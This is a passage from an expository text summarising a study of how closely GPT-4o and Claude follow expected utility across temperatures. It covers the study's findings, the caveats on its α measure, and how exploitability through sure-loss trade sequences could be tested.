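GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely as the temperature rose. On the urn gambles, its α fell from about 110 to 52. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so it could have missed one as large as GPT-4o's.

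Helzner warns against using α to rank the models by how rational they are. The models assessed each claim or gamble in writing before choosing on the basis of these assessments, so α describes both steps together. The method also estimates beliefs and utilities from the same choices, so a model that avoided unclear odds could get a high α if the method attributed pessimistic beliefs to it. Options that a model cannot rank also cause the same problem for the formula as Ines's careers did.

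The study also did not test the models on trades that could lead them into a sure loss. A low α would not show that a model was exploitable, because the model might choose erratically between gambles and still refuse to buy back something it had just given away. To test for exploitability, experimenters would have to offer it sequences of trades like the dealer's, tell it each sequence in advance, and vary whether it could remember what it had turned down.
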